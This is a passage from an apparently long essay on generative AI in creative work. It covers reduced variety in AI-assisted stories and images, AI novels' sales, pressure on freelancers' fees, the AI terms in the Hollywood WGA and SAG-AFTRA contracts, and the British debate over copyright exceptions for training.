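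Doshi and Hauser found this pattern with a slightly different measure, which compares each story with the average of the others. Access to AI ideas made the stories more alike, by about a tenth of the range of similarity among stories that people wrote without AI. They call this a social dilemma, because each writer is better off using AI but together they produce a narrower set of stories.

The later evidence on variety is stronger than the evidence on quality. Holzner and colleagues estimated that diversity fell by 0.86 standard deviations, about three times the gain in creativity, though only a minority of their studies measured diversity. According to *Individual Gain, Collective Loss* (2026), Moon, Green and Kushlev found that essays by people added two to eight times as much diversity as essays by GPT-4. That comparison leaves out people who write with AI, who usually change at least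 some of its output.

Nguyen, Tschiatschek and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamics of Collective Diversity in Human-AI Co-Creation for Creative Tasks*, tested several ways for people and AI to work together. They collected 50 answers to each of eight tasks for each arrangement. One task was to explain why stars might be vanishing from the sky one by one. People suggested that aliens were draining them, that a cloud was drifting past, or that the world was an illusion whose artist was erasing the stars. Three of the AI's answers were a sheet of dark matter, a sheet of living dark matter, and a living wave of dark matter.

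The effect on a whole society depends on how many people use AI. If a fraction x of them do, two works picked at random both come from AI users with probability x², both from non-users with probability (1 − x)², and one from each with probability 2x(1 − x). Hence

D(x) = (1 − x)² × D(non-users) + 2x(1 − x) × D(between) + x² × D(users).

Suppose non-users' works have a variety of 0.7 and users' works 0.4, and the average distance between the two kinds is 0.8 because AI-assisted stories differ from the rest. When a fifth of people use AI, D rises slightly, from 0.7 to 0.72. It is about 0.68 when half use AI and 0.4 when everyone does. The first users increase variety by adding a new kind of story, but variety falls as these stories replace the others. Several of Nguyen and colleagues' curves also peaked at partial adoption, mainly when the AI drew on several models. However, they simulated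 adoption by mixing answers from separate groups and did not observe people deciding whether to use AI.

### Where the person comes in

How varied stories remain also depends on which tasks people leave to the program. In *What Is the Role for Humans in Creative Writing?* (2026), Li, Hu and colleagues passed stories along a chain of planning, writing, and two rounds of review and revision, with a different person or AI agent at each stage. They collected 427 stories with the help of 333 people. Stories from all-AI chains were rated more creative than those from all-human chains but were less varied. When a person did the planning and AI did the rest, the stories kept the higher creativity ratings and became more varied. Human revision also increased variety but lowered the ratings.

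Li and colleagues' experiment supports the companies' usual division of labor, in which the person has the idea and the program carries it out. That combination was the most successful one they tested. But Nguyen and colleagues found more variety when AI supplied the ideas and people wrote the final text than when the roles were reversed. The most likely explanation is that AI revised the human drafts twice in Li and colleagues' chains and smoothed out whatever was unusual in them, whereas Nguyen and colleagues left the human text unchanged.

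Developers could also reduce this sameness. When Nguyen and colleagues replaced their single model with a mixture of five models and many invented personas, variety was higher in most arrangements. *Diverse AI Personas Can Mitigate the Homogenization Effect in Human-AI Collaborative Ideation* (2025) proposes a similar remedy. Sameness is therefore avoidable, but companies have little commercial reason to fix it, because a customer who gets a good story has no reason to complain that a stranger got a similar one.

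### Styles outside the mainstream

An average can hide the loss of a small tradition. Suppose 95 of 100 stories belong to a mainstream tradition and five to another. Stories are on average 0.6 apart within a tradition and 0.9 apart across traditions, so D, the average distance across all pairs, is about 0.63. If the five writers adopt the mainstream style, D falls only to 0.60, even though their tradition has disappeared. The loss would be clearer under the persona paper's definition of diversity, which separates the number of kinds of work from how evenly they occur and how far apart they are.

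AI assistance may already be pushing writers outside the West towards Western styles. Li and colleagues cite research finding that it moves culturally distinctive writing towards the styles the model represents most strongly, and a study cited in *Incentives Shape How Humans Co-Create with Generative AI* (2026) identifies these as Western styles. Writers outside the West are among the people to whom generative AI is supposed to open creative work, and that claim is weaker if they have to adopt a Western style to use it.

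### What happened to pictures

Zhou and Lee (2024), in *Generative artificial intelligence, human creativity, and art*, studied artists outside the laboratory, using more than four million artworks by over 50,000 users of an online platform. A summary from their university, the Digital Business Institute's *Generative AI, Human Creativity and Art* (2024), reports that artists who adopted image generators doubled their output in the first month and later settled at about 25 per cent above their old rate. Their most unusual subjects became more unusual, but their average subject became less so. Visual novelty, or how new the pictures looked regardless of subject, declined both on average and at its peak.

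Zhou, Lee and Gu (2025), in *Who expands the human creative frontier with generative AI*, followed this up by studying 31,076 creators between August 2021 and December 2023. They described the subject of each picture in words and plotted it as a point in a space where similar subjects lie close together. They then identified the outermost points, the ones that a rubber band stretched around the whole collection would touch.

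After the release of Midjourney in 2022, artists who used AI found about 2 per cent more of these outlying subjects than similar artists who didn't. The researchers calculate that AI users would have found about 2 per cent fewer if they had made only as many pictures as the others. They found more new subjects because they made more pictures, even though each picture was less likely to produce one. For someone who wants more new ideas in the world, the higher total matters most.

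New ideas also came from more people. Before image generators, the top tenth of the artists who later adopted AI contributed nearly 35 per cent of their group's unusual subjects. By late 2023 their share had fallen to about 23 per cent, while the top tenth of non-users still contributed more than 30 per cent of their own group's. This is some of the best evidence for the democratisation claim, although most of the platform's users are hobbyists and pictures with unusual subjects are not necessarily good.

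On this platform, the companies can fairly say that image generators widened the range of subjects, though critics can also fairly say that the pictures look more alike.

### Where the default style comes from

The developer's choices account for some of this sameness. When a prompt for a wedding picture doesn't mention clothes or a setting, the model uses those most common in its training pictures of weddings. Bryan-Kinns and Grierson (2026), in *Creative Practice Challenging Dominant Generative AI Discourses*, argue that commercial models favour mainstream styles because they need enormous training collections. A style that exists in only a few hundred recordings makes up very little of a collection of millions.

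Developers then tune the model, often by showing people two outputs and adjusting the model to produce more of the kind they prefer. This can exaggerate a mild preference. If 60 per cent of raters prefer glossy lighting, a model tuned to satisfy most raters will use it nearly every time, and the other 40 per cent will rarely see what they wanted. Woodbridge and O'Hare blame tuning for the relentlessly cheerful prose, full of words like "delve" and "tapestry", that reveals when people have written with AI. They don't test this, but it is plausible.

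Content rules narrow the range further. Swift and Chattopadhyay analysed posts by Photoshop users, some of whom complained that Generative Fill kept rejecting legitimate pictures with nudity, a traditional subject in art. Others wanted strict rules because the same feature could produce fake nude images of real people. Any such rule restricts beginners who rely on the program more than experienced retouchers, who can do a rejected edit by hand.

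### Artists' own datasets and models

Artists can escape the defaults by changing the model. They can't do this with a program available only on a company's website, but Stable Diffusion's developers let anyone download the model and train it further. A popular method, low-rank adaptation, leaves the original model unchanged and trains a small set of extra numbers that steer it towards, for example, one painter's brushwork. This requires only a modest collection of pictures. Artists can also add other programs that set a figure's pose or the layout of a scene.

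Bryan-Kinns and Grierson describe artists and musicians who build their own datasets and share open collections of models, partly to include styles that commercial products neglect and partly to keep ownership of their work. A musician who trains a small model on her own recordings also knows exactly what data went into it.

Zhou and colleagues' results suggest that this kind of control matters. The range of subjects widened after the release of Stable Diffusion 1.5 in October 2022, when people began sharing adapted models. It had not widened right after the release of Midjourney, which people could only use through the company's service. The researchers consider the open model a likely cause, but other image generators were improving at the same time, and artists were getting better at using them.

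Adapting a model also takes time, a fairly powerful computer and some technical skill. These are among the obstacles that generative AI was supposed to remove, so people who already have money and training may gain the most control. An adapted model still contains what its original developer put into it, including any work taken without permission. An artist can avoid this by training a model only on her own archive, but that model can do much less.

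### Finding an audience

Novels with AI text sell. Chakrabarty and colleagues matched their 14,419 self-published novels, released since January 2023, with daily sales records. They classified a book as having substantial AI text if their software attributed more than a quarter of it to AI. These books made up 20 per cent of the titles and 12.1 per cent of the sales in the period around release. Their share of all sales in the sample rose from almost nothing in early 2023 to about 20 per cent by the second quarter of 2026, and by the end of the period they made up 31 per cent of new entrants to the top 25 in their genres. The researchers compiled these top 25s from their own sample, not from Amazon's bestseller lists.

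The figures show that AI books have an audience, but established authors use AI too, so the figures don't show whether newcomers have one. Reimers and Waldfogel address this more directly by following authors' careers. They find that those who started publishing during the AI boom produce mostly little-read books, while authors from before the boom now produce more of the well-read ones. The results are more encouraging on the art platform, where Zhou and Lee find that the "favorites" users award became less concentrated among the artists who adopted AI.

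It is harder to tell whether the new books take readers from other authors. Books without AI text held about 88 per cent of the top 25 places where AI text was rarest, and only about 63 per cent where it was most common. But Reimers and Waldfogel conclude that AI has not displaced authors who were active before it. Both findings can be true, because a top 25 has only 25 places however many books come out. These authors can publish as many books as before and still be harder to find.

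Chakrabarty and colleagues also report that the number of books in their sample selling in a given quarter grew 19-fold, while the number of copies sold grew only about sevenfold. These figures exaggerate the crowding because the sample contains nothing published before 2023. It therefore began almost empty, and sales per title would probably have fallen anyway as the early books aged.

None of the novels told readers whether they contained AI text. Their sales show that people will buy such books when they aren't told, but not whether they would buy them knowingly. In 2026 the publisher Hachette canceled a horror novel, *Shy Girl*, after an independent analysis found that AI had written most of it. Guadamuz says that musicians who admit to using AI get little but abuse for it, and he expects most of them to stop mentioning it. Newcomers who depend on AI may lose their audience if it finds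 out.

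## Pay, bargaining and the claim that adoption is inevitable

Some employers turn against artists who don't use AI, even though using it may alienate audiences. *How Professional Visual Artists are Negotiating Generative AI in the Workplace* (Jiang, Taylor and Agnew, 2026) quotes a media worker whose former boss said that "employees who want a future in this company need to embrace Ai". The worker said that every department that tried AI had found it fine for some things and much worse for others, but the instruction remained in place. The boss may have been right about where the industry was heading, but a boss can also make such a prediction come true by promoting the people who act on it.

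The claim that adoption is inevitable can affect pay before any program has replaced anyone, because people negotiate according to the future they expect.

### How a belief changes a fee

Suppose an art director needs a book cover. One illustrator asks for $300 and the only other one available charges $400, so the art director hires the first. Now suppose the art director comes to believe that an image generator has an even chance of producing a usable cover for free. If it fails, the art director can hire the second illustrator for $400, so turning down the first would cost $200 on average, and the art director won't pay her more than that. If the generator's real chance of success is only one in ten, turning her down costs $360 on average and rejecting her price of $300 was a mistake, but she has still lost either the job or a third of her fee.

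If she expects every other client to reason the same way, she has no reason to wait for a better offer, so she takes the $200. Other clients hear that covers now cost $200, and the price has fallen without anyone using an image generator.

These numbers are invented, but freelancers describe similar negotiations. Hasan (2026), in *Using the Tool That Replaces You*, interviewed 30 Bangladeshi freelancers in mid-2025. One of them, whom he calls Israt Jahan, asks clients why they offer less for a design and hears, "I can do this with AI, too." Hasan points out that the client could lower the offer just by claiming that AI could do the job. That claim may have been true. Hasan also heard only the freelancers' side, and just three of the 30 described pressure on prices directly.

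Willison (2025) quotes a copywriter who now edits AI drafts at a steep discount because "most of the work is already done". The client has decided how much of the job the draft represents, and an editor who has to rewrite every sentence may disagree.

Clients who expect too much of AI can learn from experience. A web developer told Hasan that clients often build 60 to 70 per cent of a software project with AI, get stuck, and then need a fairly senior developer to finish it. The work that comes back to developers is therefore smaller and harder, and it doesn't go to beginners.

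### What creative workers expect

One American creative worker reasoned that AI was taking over the world, so they "may as well just go along with it". *AI is Taking Over the World* (2026), an article in Work and Occupations, takes its title from this remark. Ravenelle and colleagues interviewed 50 creative workers for the article and describe three outlooks. The "Hardly Worried" think their own work is uniquely safe, the "Heartbroken" expect to lose careers they love, and the "Hired Guns" often know the risks but see training or introducing AI as quick money or a new career. A union would struggle to represent all three groups, since someone who earns money by training models has little reason to support limits on training.

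Ravenelle and colleagues report that expectations about AI can differ greatly even among people in similar jobs, so they can't come only from what the programs can do. That doesn't mean AI companies created them. Unions may have helped to spread worry, since the researchers suggest that highly publicized labor negotiations over AI may make it especially common in the American creative industries.

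Many of the freelancers in Hasan's study expected AI to replace other workers. Twenty-one of the 30 used AI, 16 said it was replacing freelance work, and 13 did both. Of the 16, 11 thought the losses would fall on beginners, basic tasks or other trades. One web developer, for example, said AI had been very bad for graphic designers but that web work was still in high demand.

Hasan calls freelancers' situation an "adoption bind". Each freelancer adopts AI to stay ahead of those it replaces, but competitors and clients have the same tools, so the price of the work falls. A designer who can make a logo in fifteen minutes gains a lot when everyone else takes three days, but very little once they are just as fast. She is still better off using AI, whatever the others do. Adoption can therefore feel inevitable to each freelancer even though it results from thousands of separate decisions. Hasan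 presents the bind as a proposition to test, and none of his interviewees said that their own use of AI had lowered their prices.

*Generative AI as a Mediator in Creator Collaboration* (2026) reports that creators, like the designers in Öztaş and Arda's study, feel they must adapt to AI to avoid becoming obsolete. It also reports that a shortage of work adds to this pressure by forcing them to take on several roles.

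Yet employers and clients don't all want artists to use AI. Jiang and colleagues surveyed 378 professional visual artists between October 2025 and January 2026. Roughly a third said their bosses or clients encouraged them to use AI, a third said they were discouraged from using it, and a third reported neither. Encouragement came mostly from formal employers and discouragement from freelancers' clients, who worried about copyright, quality and reputation. A third said clients or bosses now expected work sooner, while 65 per cent had noticed no change.

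The first author, who is also an illustrator, recruited most of the artists through online communities, and 99 per cent of them disliked generative AI, so the survey can't show how common that view is among artists in general. The answers about employers are more believable, because artists who dislike AI have no obvious reason to invent clients who forbid it.

### Lost work and lower fees

Freelance platforms record the jobs that clients post, so researchers looked there early for signs of lost work. Hasan cites a study by Demirci, Hannane and Zhu, who found that posts for easily automated writing and coding jobs fell by 21 per cent, relative to more manual work, within eight months of ChatGPT's release. Posts for image creation fell by 17 per cent after image generators arrived. *When AI Agents Compete for Jobs* (2025), which reviews this research, adds that artistic freelancers, even highly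 skilled ones, lost work and earnings, and that demand for writing and translation fell most sharply for short jobs.

Demand dropped while ChatGPT was still making obvious mistakes. Clients may have overestimated it, or they may have needed only simple product descriptions that it could already write. A count of job posts can't separate the two explanations.

Freelancers can lose income by getting fewer jobs or by earning less for each one. *AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence* (2025) reports that translators' earnings fell without much change in prices, so they must have lost work. On a Chinese platform for commissioned art, by contrast, *The Impact of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Market Equilibrium* (2023) found that average prices fell by 64 per cent but orders and total revenue rose, with established artists getting most of the benefit. At those prices, an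 artist needs almost three times as many orders to earn the same income, which may be feasible with AI but hardly without it. The growth came mainly from individuals rather than businesses, which supports the companies' claim that cheap pictures reach people who would never have commissioned one.

Goldberg and Lam (2025), in *Generative AI in Equilibrium*, studied a large website that sells stock images, the ready-made pictures that businesses and journalists use. In December 2022 the site began to accept AI images if artists labelled them, but for legal reasons it kept them out of markets involving brand names. Goldberg and Lam could therefore isolate the effect of AI unusually well by comparing markets that allowed it with markets that didn't, before and after the change. The site charges the same price for every image, so AI could change how many images an artist sold but not their price.

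*Generative AI & Creative Goods* (Goldberg, 2026) estimates that AI increased total sales by 82 per cent and reduced sales of images made without AI by 28 per cent. The number of active artists working without AI fell by 29 per cent. Since sales and artist numbers fell by about the same proportion, artists who continued without AI probably sold about as much as before on average, and the losses fell mainly on those who left. Some of those who left may have switched to AI. The study's first version estimated that total sales grew by only 39 per cent, so the exact figures are still uncertain, but both versions found that artists working without AI left as the market grew.

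National statistics suggest a milder effect. *The Labor Market Effect of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Artists* (2025) uses data from 2017 to 2024 to compare American artistic occupations that are more and less exposed to language models. In *AI Is Changing Creative Work, but the Arts Aren't Disappearing*, Makridis reports little evidence so far of a broad fall in artists' earnings. *Creative Work in the Age of Generative AI* interprets the early signs as a change in what creative workers do and how much they work, and warns that effects on the distribution of earnings may come later.

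This doesn't contradict the losses on the platforms. National figures for an occupation include salaried art directors as well as people who sell logos for a few dollars, so the average can stay level while the logo sellers lose work. People who give up illustration are also no longer counted in illustrators' average earnings. The data end in 2024, before the much more capable models of the past two years.

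Some of the demand has also moved elsewhere. *The Rebundling of Freelance Work in the AI Age* (2026) finds that AI-related postings on the freelance platform Upwork had fixed-price budgets about 52 per cent higher than other postings in the same month and category of work. But these may be broader projects that combine many skills, so a larger budget doesn't necessarily mean better hourly pay. Adobe's *How AI Is Redistributing Creative Work* (2026) finds "redistribution rather than replacement", based partly on a six-month rise in American job postings for creative professionals. But Adobe sells generative AI tools, and six months is a short time to judge a labor market.

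Artists give a bleaker account. In the survey by Jiang and colleagues, 54 per cent said that AI had reduced their income and 90 per cent that it had reduced their opportunities to earn income. Some of those who reported fewer opportunities but no loss of income may have replaced the work they lost, while others may have been thinking of work they expect to lose. In 2024, a British project with public research funding worked with four unions and held workshops and surveys with 335 creative workers. Queen Mary University of London summarized the mood in the title *Creative industry workers feel job worth and security under threat from AI*. Both studies probably attracted more people with a grievance than a random sample would have.

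### Forecasts of lost income

Forecasts have been larger than any of these measurements. *Governance of Generative AI in Creative Work* (Kyi, Mahuli and colleagues, 2025) cites a 2024 report which estimated that generative AI would affect or replace more than 203,000 American entertainment jobs by 2026. The Animation Guild and other artists' organizations commissioned the report, which was based on a survey of executives. Although 2026 is almost over, the estimate is hard to check because it includes both animators who lose their jobs and those who keep them but work differently.

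CISAC, an international confederation of societies that collect royalties for creators, commissioned a forecast from the consultancy PMP Strategy in 2024. The forecast put 24 per cent of music creators' income and 21 per cent of audiovisual creators' income at risk by 2028. UNESCO gave the same percentages in a 2026 report, so the two reports shouldn't count as independent estimates. CISAC campaigns for AI companies to pay its members, and a large projected loss helps its case. The forecast could still be right, but it doesn't measure losses that have already happened.

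Forecasts of lost income can also strengthen the claim that adoption is inevitable, though the organizations that pay for them want the opposite. A client who reads that musicians are about to lose a quarter of their income may offer less for a jingle, and a musician who has read the same article may accept the lower fee.

Predictions about creative work have a poor record. In 2017 the Oxford researchers Frey and Osborne predicted that it was unlikely to be automated, which Öztaş and Arda consider refuted. *GenAI and Creative Labor* (2026) describes a long-standing view that human judgment, interpretation and expression protected creative workers from automation. Ten years ago that view probably seemed as safe as the claim that adoption is inevitable seems to some people now.

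### What the Hollywood unions won

A freelancer can't escape the adoption bind alone, and freelancers find it hard to act together. One of Hasan's interviewees belonged to a community with an unwritten rule against designing a logo for less than five dollars. Designers now charge one, two or three dollars, which he blamed on newcomers who underbid, and then on design templates and AI. In the United States, antitrust law generally prevents independent contractors from agreeing on prices, whereas employees can bargain through a union.

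Hollywood's writers and actors have bargained over AI twice since ChatGPT came out. The Writers Guild of America (WGA) reached its first agreement on AI with the studios in September 2023, ending a 148-day strike (DLA Piper, 2023). The contract doesn't ban AI, although Showbiz411 headlined its report *A.I. Banned*. A writer can use AI if the company agrees, as GameSpot's *Everything Hollywood Writers Got In Their New Contract* notes, but the company can't require it. The company must also tell writers if any material it gives them came from AI, as The A.V. Club's *Here's what the Writers Guild is getting in its extra-long new contract* recalls.

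The terms on credit and pay matter most. Under the contract, AI output isn't literary material, and a studio can't use it to reduce a writer's credit or fee. If a studio generates a draft and hires a writer to fix it, it can't justify paying her the lower rate for a rewrite by arguing that a script already exists. The copywriter's steep discount rests on that same argument. The program is equally capable in both cases, but only the screenwriter has a union contract.

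The contract did not settle whether studios may use scripts to train AI. The guild only reserved the right to argue that they may not. The 2026 contract, which runs until May 2030, keeps the earlier protections and adds a little to them. According to the WGA's summary, a company that licenses writers' work to train a commercial AI system must notify the guild in writing, and the guild can ask to discuss the licence, including any payment to writers. These terms give the guild no veto and do not guarantee payment. The summary mentions only licences, so the terms it describes do not help against a developer that trains on scripts without one.

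The AI terms leave two other gaps. A company can't order a writer to use AI, but a writer who thinks her colleagues are delivering faster with it may feel she has little choice. The terms also protect the writers a company hires but don't require it to hire more. The WGA says an industry contraction has reduced the number of jobs. Its main concern in 2026 was its health fund, not AI. Members approved the deal by 4,282 votes to 456, according to WGA (2026).

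The actors' union, SAG-AFTRA, faces a more direct threat, because software can imitate a particular person or invent a new one. Its 2023 contract dealt mainly with imitation, requiring producers to get an actor's consent to make and use a digital replica of them, and to pay for it. If the actor helped make the replica for a film, the payment usually depended on how many days the actor would have worked. The protections against invented performers were weaker. A producer who wanted to cast one in a human role had to notify the union and bargain with it.

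In September 2025, the company Particle6 presented a synthetic actress called Tilly Norwood at a film festival in Zurich. Woodbridge and O'Hare quote SAG-AFTRA's response that she was "not an actor". TheWrap's *SAG-AFTRA Reveals Details of 4-Year Agreement With Studios, Including Merged Pension Plan* reports the terms the union obtained the following May. Producers state that they don't intend to use synthetic performers in human roles unless they bring "significant additional value" to the film. Producers also need an "articulable business reason" to scan an actor for a replica, and they can't use a replica to replace an actor during a strike.

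The strike clause is particularly useful to the union because a strike works by stopping production. If studios could keep filming with replicas, they would have much less need to reach a deal, and actors would have less leverage on every other subject, including pensions.

The strength of the clause on synthetic performers will depend largely on how arbitrators interpret "significant additional value". The contract doesn't define the phrase, as TheWrap's *SAG-AFTRA’s New AI Protections* reports, and a producer could argue that saving several million dollars is valuable. But the producer must show an advantage over a digital replica of a union actor as well as over the actor. If the two sides can't agree, the union can go to an arbitrator and seek damages that may exceed what an actor would have earned. If damages couldn't exceed those earnings, a studio that broke the rule would risk paying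 only what it would have paid anyway. Union leaders expect these terms to confine synthetic performers to a small number of cases, according to RedShark News. Members ratified the contract with over 91 per cent in favor, as TheWrap's *SAG-AFTRA Members Ratify New Contract With Over 91% Approval* reports.

These unions had existing contracts and could shut down an industry, which few artists can do. In the survey by Jiang and colleagues, 38 per cent of respondents worked in a field with organized labor, but only 12 per cent belonged to a union. More than half said AI had reduced their individual bargaining power.

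### Refusals

The inevitability claim is partly true, since some people in every creative field already use AI and some will continue to. But the claim also implies that refusing is pointless, and some businesses and artists have achieved something by refusing.

Woodbridge and O'Hare record that Bandcamp, an online music store, banned AI music in January 2026. Artists told Jiang and colleagues that most conventions keep AI out of the areas where artists sell their work, that publishers enforce bans, and that art directors blacklist illustrators they catch using it. About 85 per cent of the artists in the survey never use generative AI at work, and three quarters of those who answered a question about their living earn it mainly from art. One illustrator and printer said that the spread of AI pictures had "just brought me more customers".

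Adobe's survey gives almost the opposite impression, with 75 per cent of creators calling AI integrated into or essential to their work. Neither survey represents the whole profession well, because a software company and an illustrator who recruits through friends will reach different people. Still, many of the artists Jiang and colleagues found earn a living.

Refusing to use AI can even be an advantage. Hwang (2025) compared freelancers on Upwork and on Behance, a portfolio site for designers. Creative freelancers who labelled their work as made with AI did worse, whereas advertising AI skills helped freelancers in other fields. The creative freelancers who used the label were already smaller and less popular, so the label may not explain the whole difference. *The impacts of Generative AI on the meaningfulness of creative work* (Montefiore, Formosa and colleagues, 2026) also describes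 an emerging "penalty for AI use".

An artist who refuses to use AI still has to compete with it. In a survey by Jiang and colleagues, 80 per cent of artists said they compete with AI. Bandcamp can keep generated songs out of its store, but a musician who sells there may still lose an advertising job to one. Refusing AI tends to succeed where buyers care who made the work, and a company that needs background music for a training video may not care.

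### Whether capability explains the pressure

Perhaps employers push AI because it works. Hasan cites an experiment by Noy and Zhang in which ChatGPT cut the time professionals spent on writing tasks by 40 per cent and improved the results by 18 per cent. A manager who had read only that study would have good reason to recommend ChatGPT, even without believing that AI adoption is inevitable.

Painters in China seem to have changed their minds about AI by using it. In *Tracing Generative AI in Digital Art* (2025), their average rating of AI in creative work rose from 1.20 in 2022 to 8.07 in 2024. The study attributes the change to the programs becoming more visible and more useful in the painters' daily work. One artist surveyed by Jiang and colleagues had given up on image generators because they "consistently failed to produce useable results". As models improve, fewer artists will have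 that reason to refuse to use them.

A program can take work from a good illustrator without matching the quality of her work. The Dais' *The Art in Artificial Intelligence* argues that companies may widely adopt imperfect output when mistakes matter little and the savings are large. The boss who kept pushing AI after mixed reports from every department may therefore have weighed the costs sensibly.

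However, AI's capabilities only partly explain how much workers use it. *What Work Does Generative AI Do?* uses a nationally representative survey to compare workers' use of AI with "exposure scores", which estimate how much of a job AI could affect. The scores explain some of the variation between occupations and tasks but far from all of it, and in most occupations fewer than half of workers use AI. Habit, cost, law, company policy and beliefs about the future could all help explain the remaining variation.

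On the stock image site, the same technology had different effects depending on what the site and the law allowed. AI programs could draw pictures containing brand names as easily as pictures without them, but artists could sell only the pictures without them. Goldberg and Lam also found that fewer artists working without AI left the markets for pictures of people, probably because the site requires a legal release from anyone whose likeness appears, which is harder to provide for a generated face.

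The best evidence that employers believe the inevitability claim comes from contract talks. In Petre and Ticona's *The Starving Artist vs. A.I.* (2025), Sam Wheeler, executive director of the Writers Guild of America East, says that media companies resist AI protections as stubbornly as they resist paying for health care, even when they seem to have no concrete plan for AI, just "the certainty that one will present itself". Sociologists Petre and Ticona explain this with the theory that organizations copy one another when they don't understand a technology. A company may adopt AI because its rivals have, and its rivals then take its decision as further evidence for adopting it.

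Wheeler negotiates against these companies, so he isn't a neutral witness. A company might also refuse to sign away an option simply because it loses nothing by keeping it, whatever it believed about the future. But he describes executives who gave up something in negotiations, or at least used up time and goodwill, for the sake of a use of AI they couldn't yet name, and the programs' present abilities can't fully explain why they did so.

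Workers' expectations may have a slower effect. An illustrator told Jiang and colleagues that younger artists were giving up because they saw no future in art. Petre and Ticona point out that the junior jobs AI is taking over, such as coloring comics, also used to pay the rent while artists improved. If enough beginners leave, publishers will eventually have fewer experienced illustrators to hire and will use AI for covers they would rather commission from a person.

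## How claims about progress fare in copyright policy

A screenwriter's union contract can't stop a developer that never signed it from training on her scripts. Copyright law might, because somebody has to download and store a copy of a script or picture before a model can be trained on it. According to the law firm Faegre Drinker (2026), that copying infringes copyright in Britain unless the developer has a licence or a statutory exception applies.

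The default matters because most rights holders will do nothing, whatever the law. Suppose a developer wants the portfolios of 1,000 illustrators, and only 100 of them answer letters about licensing or know how to opt out. With no change in the illustrators' opinions, the developer gets at most 100 portfolios if it needs permission and at least 900 if it can use anything whose owner hasn't opted out.

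Many artists don't know whether developers have trained AI on their work, and so whether they have anything to object to. The UK Government's *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence* (2026), an impact assessment of possible changes to the law, cites a survey by an organization that manages artists' rights. In the survey, 22 per cent of the artists said developers had used their work for training, and 63 per cent weren't sure.

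The default also matters when negotiations fail, because a developer that needs permission must then do without the work, while one covered by a broad exception can use it anyway. An opt-out gives some bargaining power back to the owners who use it, who will often be publishers and labels with legal departments.

The European Union has had an opt-out since 2019. In *The Battle for Data*, a policy brief for the Lisbon Council, a Brussels think tank, Biga (2026) argues that the opt-out works only if owners can reserve their rights in a standard machine-readable form. No such standard exists yet, according to the British assessment. Some web crawlers ignore owners' instructions, and a site that blocks crawlers may disappear from search results. Support for an opt-out still extends beyond AI companies. Responding to the British consultation on behalf of the Open Future Foundation, Keller (2025)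 called the European rule a sensible balance between rights holders, developers and the general public.

### The developers' arguments and the replies

Developers' broadest argument is about economic growth. The British assessment cites an OECD estimate that AI could add 0.4 to 1.3 percentage points to productivity growth, worth £55 to £140 billion in 2030. But the estimate covers the use of AI across the whole economy, and British businesses can use models trained abroad. Nobody knows how much of the benefit depends on British copyright law, and the assessment puts no monetary value on any of the options it considers.

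Ministers and campaigners for rights holders often say that Britain's creative industries contribute £146 billion to the economy. However, £62 billion of that comes from software and computer services, a category that includes AI developers, so the total includes some of the companies from which the creative industries supposedly need protection. Without software and computer services, it would be £84 billion.

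The Digital Creators Coalition (2026), which represents film, music, publishing and other creative organizations, adds that AI companies need a steady supply of good new work and would eventually suffer if creators stopped producing it. This is plausible, but it doesn't show how much less people would create under a particular exception. In *ARIA, APRA AMCOS Heads Respond To Calls For Pro-AI Copyright Overhaul*, Jenke (2026) reports another reply from the Australian music industry, that no earlier technology needed exemptions like these to succeed. That claim is too strong, because in 1909 the United States let manufacturers of piano rolls and records reproduce songs for a fixed fee once the composer had allowed one recording, and in 1998 it protected internet companies from liability for much of what their users uploaded.

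Companies also appeal to national competition. In March 2025 OpenAI told the White House that the race for AI would effectively be over if Chinese developers had free access to data and American ones lost the right to train on copyrighted work. In smaller countries, the argument is instead that strict rules will drive developers to more permissive countries, as Biga warns. The British assessment partly supports this, describing copyright as a significant constraint on training general-purpose models in Britain. But it also found no evidence that anyone trains the most advanced models in British data centres, so Britain had little such training to lose.

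Companies can make the same argument to every government. If Britain, Australia and Canada all adopt an exception to attract data centres, none of them gains an advantage, but developers get the works for free in all three. In a letter to the Australian prime minister, News/Media Alliance (2026) and dozens of other organizations call this a race to the bottom. Biga acknowledges that description but thinks policymakers can't ignore how easily developers can move their work elsewhere.

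Another argument is that training a model is like reading. A novelist learns from thousands of books without paying their authors for the influence, so, the argument goes, a model's developer shouldn't have to pay either. Judge William Alsup accepted much of this in 2025, in a case that authors brought against Anthropic. He compared their complaint to objecting that teaching schoolchildren to write well would lead to competing books. Two days later, in a case against Meta, Judge Vince Chhabria rejected the comparison, because a schoolchild can't produce countless competing books in almost no time.

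The comparison with reading also leaves out copying, since a person can read a library book without making a copy but a developer stores one. Even if training resembles reading, that doesn't explain why a developer should get the book for free. The British assessment quotes OpenAI telling a House of Lords committee that nobody could build the best current models from uncopyrighted material alone. If so, copyrighted material is valuable to developers, but its value does little to settle who should pay for it.

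Google, Amazon and Meta told an Australian Senate inquiry that training on Australian content ensures that AI output represents Australian culture. The committee called the idea "farcical" in its 2024 report, according to IF Magazine. The companies have a point, because models favor whatever is common in their training data, but a model trained on licensed Australian novels would represent Australia just as well.

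The strongest argument for an exception is that a developer can negotiate with Universal Music but can hardly find and pay the owner of every photograph and blog post on the internet. According to Australasian Lawyer's *Anthropic ties $21.6bn Australian investment to copyright certainty* (2026), Anthropic described this to Australian officials as the problem of a "long tail" of small rights holders. Biga calls it the tragedy of the anticommons, an economist's term for what happens when so many people can veto a project that nobody can carry it out, even if everyone would gain from it.

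The Australian songwriters' collecting society APRA AMCOS replies that companies haven't tried to get licences. It told a parliamentary inquiry that no major AI platform had asked to license copyright material in Australia in four years. Collecting societies exist because a radio station can't negotiate with every songwriter, and one licence from a society covers a huge number of songs. This is a good answer for music, but it works less well for a photographer who belongs to no society. According to the British assessment, most of the deals reported so far are between large rights holders and large developers.

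One solution for the long tail of copyright owners is extended collective licensing, in which a collecting society also licenses non-members' work and pays them if it can find them. News/Media Alliance and its co-signatories also oppose a vague version of this because it would take control away from owners. Their objection is reasonable, but it doesn't solve the developers' practical problem.

### Britain drops its preferred option

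The British government held its consultation from 17 December 2024 to 25 February 2025, according to its *Report on Copyright and Artificial Intelligence* (2026). It offered four options and preferred a copyright exception with an opt-out, supported by more transparency from developers. The Tony Blair Institute, whose founder's government popularized the phrase "creative industries", examined the proposal in *Rebooting Copyright* and argued that unclear copyright law was impeding innovation while failing to address creators' concerns about consent and pay.

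About 11,500 people and organizations responded, 10,112 of them through the online portal, according to Woodbridge and O'Hare. The portal's results were lopsided, and Wiggin's *AI and copyright government publishes progress statement following consultation* sets them out in full.

| Option | What a developer would need | Portal responses |
|---|---|---|
| No change | Permission, unless an existing exception applies | 7% |
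| Stronger copyright | A licence in all cases | 88% |
| Broad exception | No permission, even if the owner objects | 0.5% |
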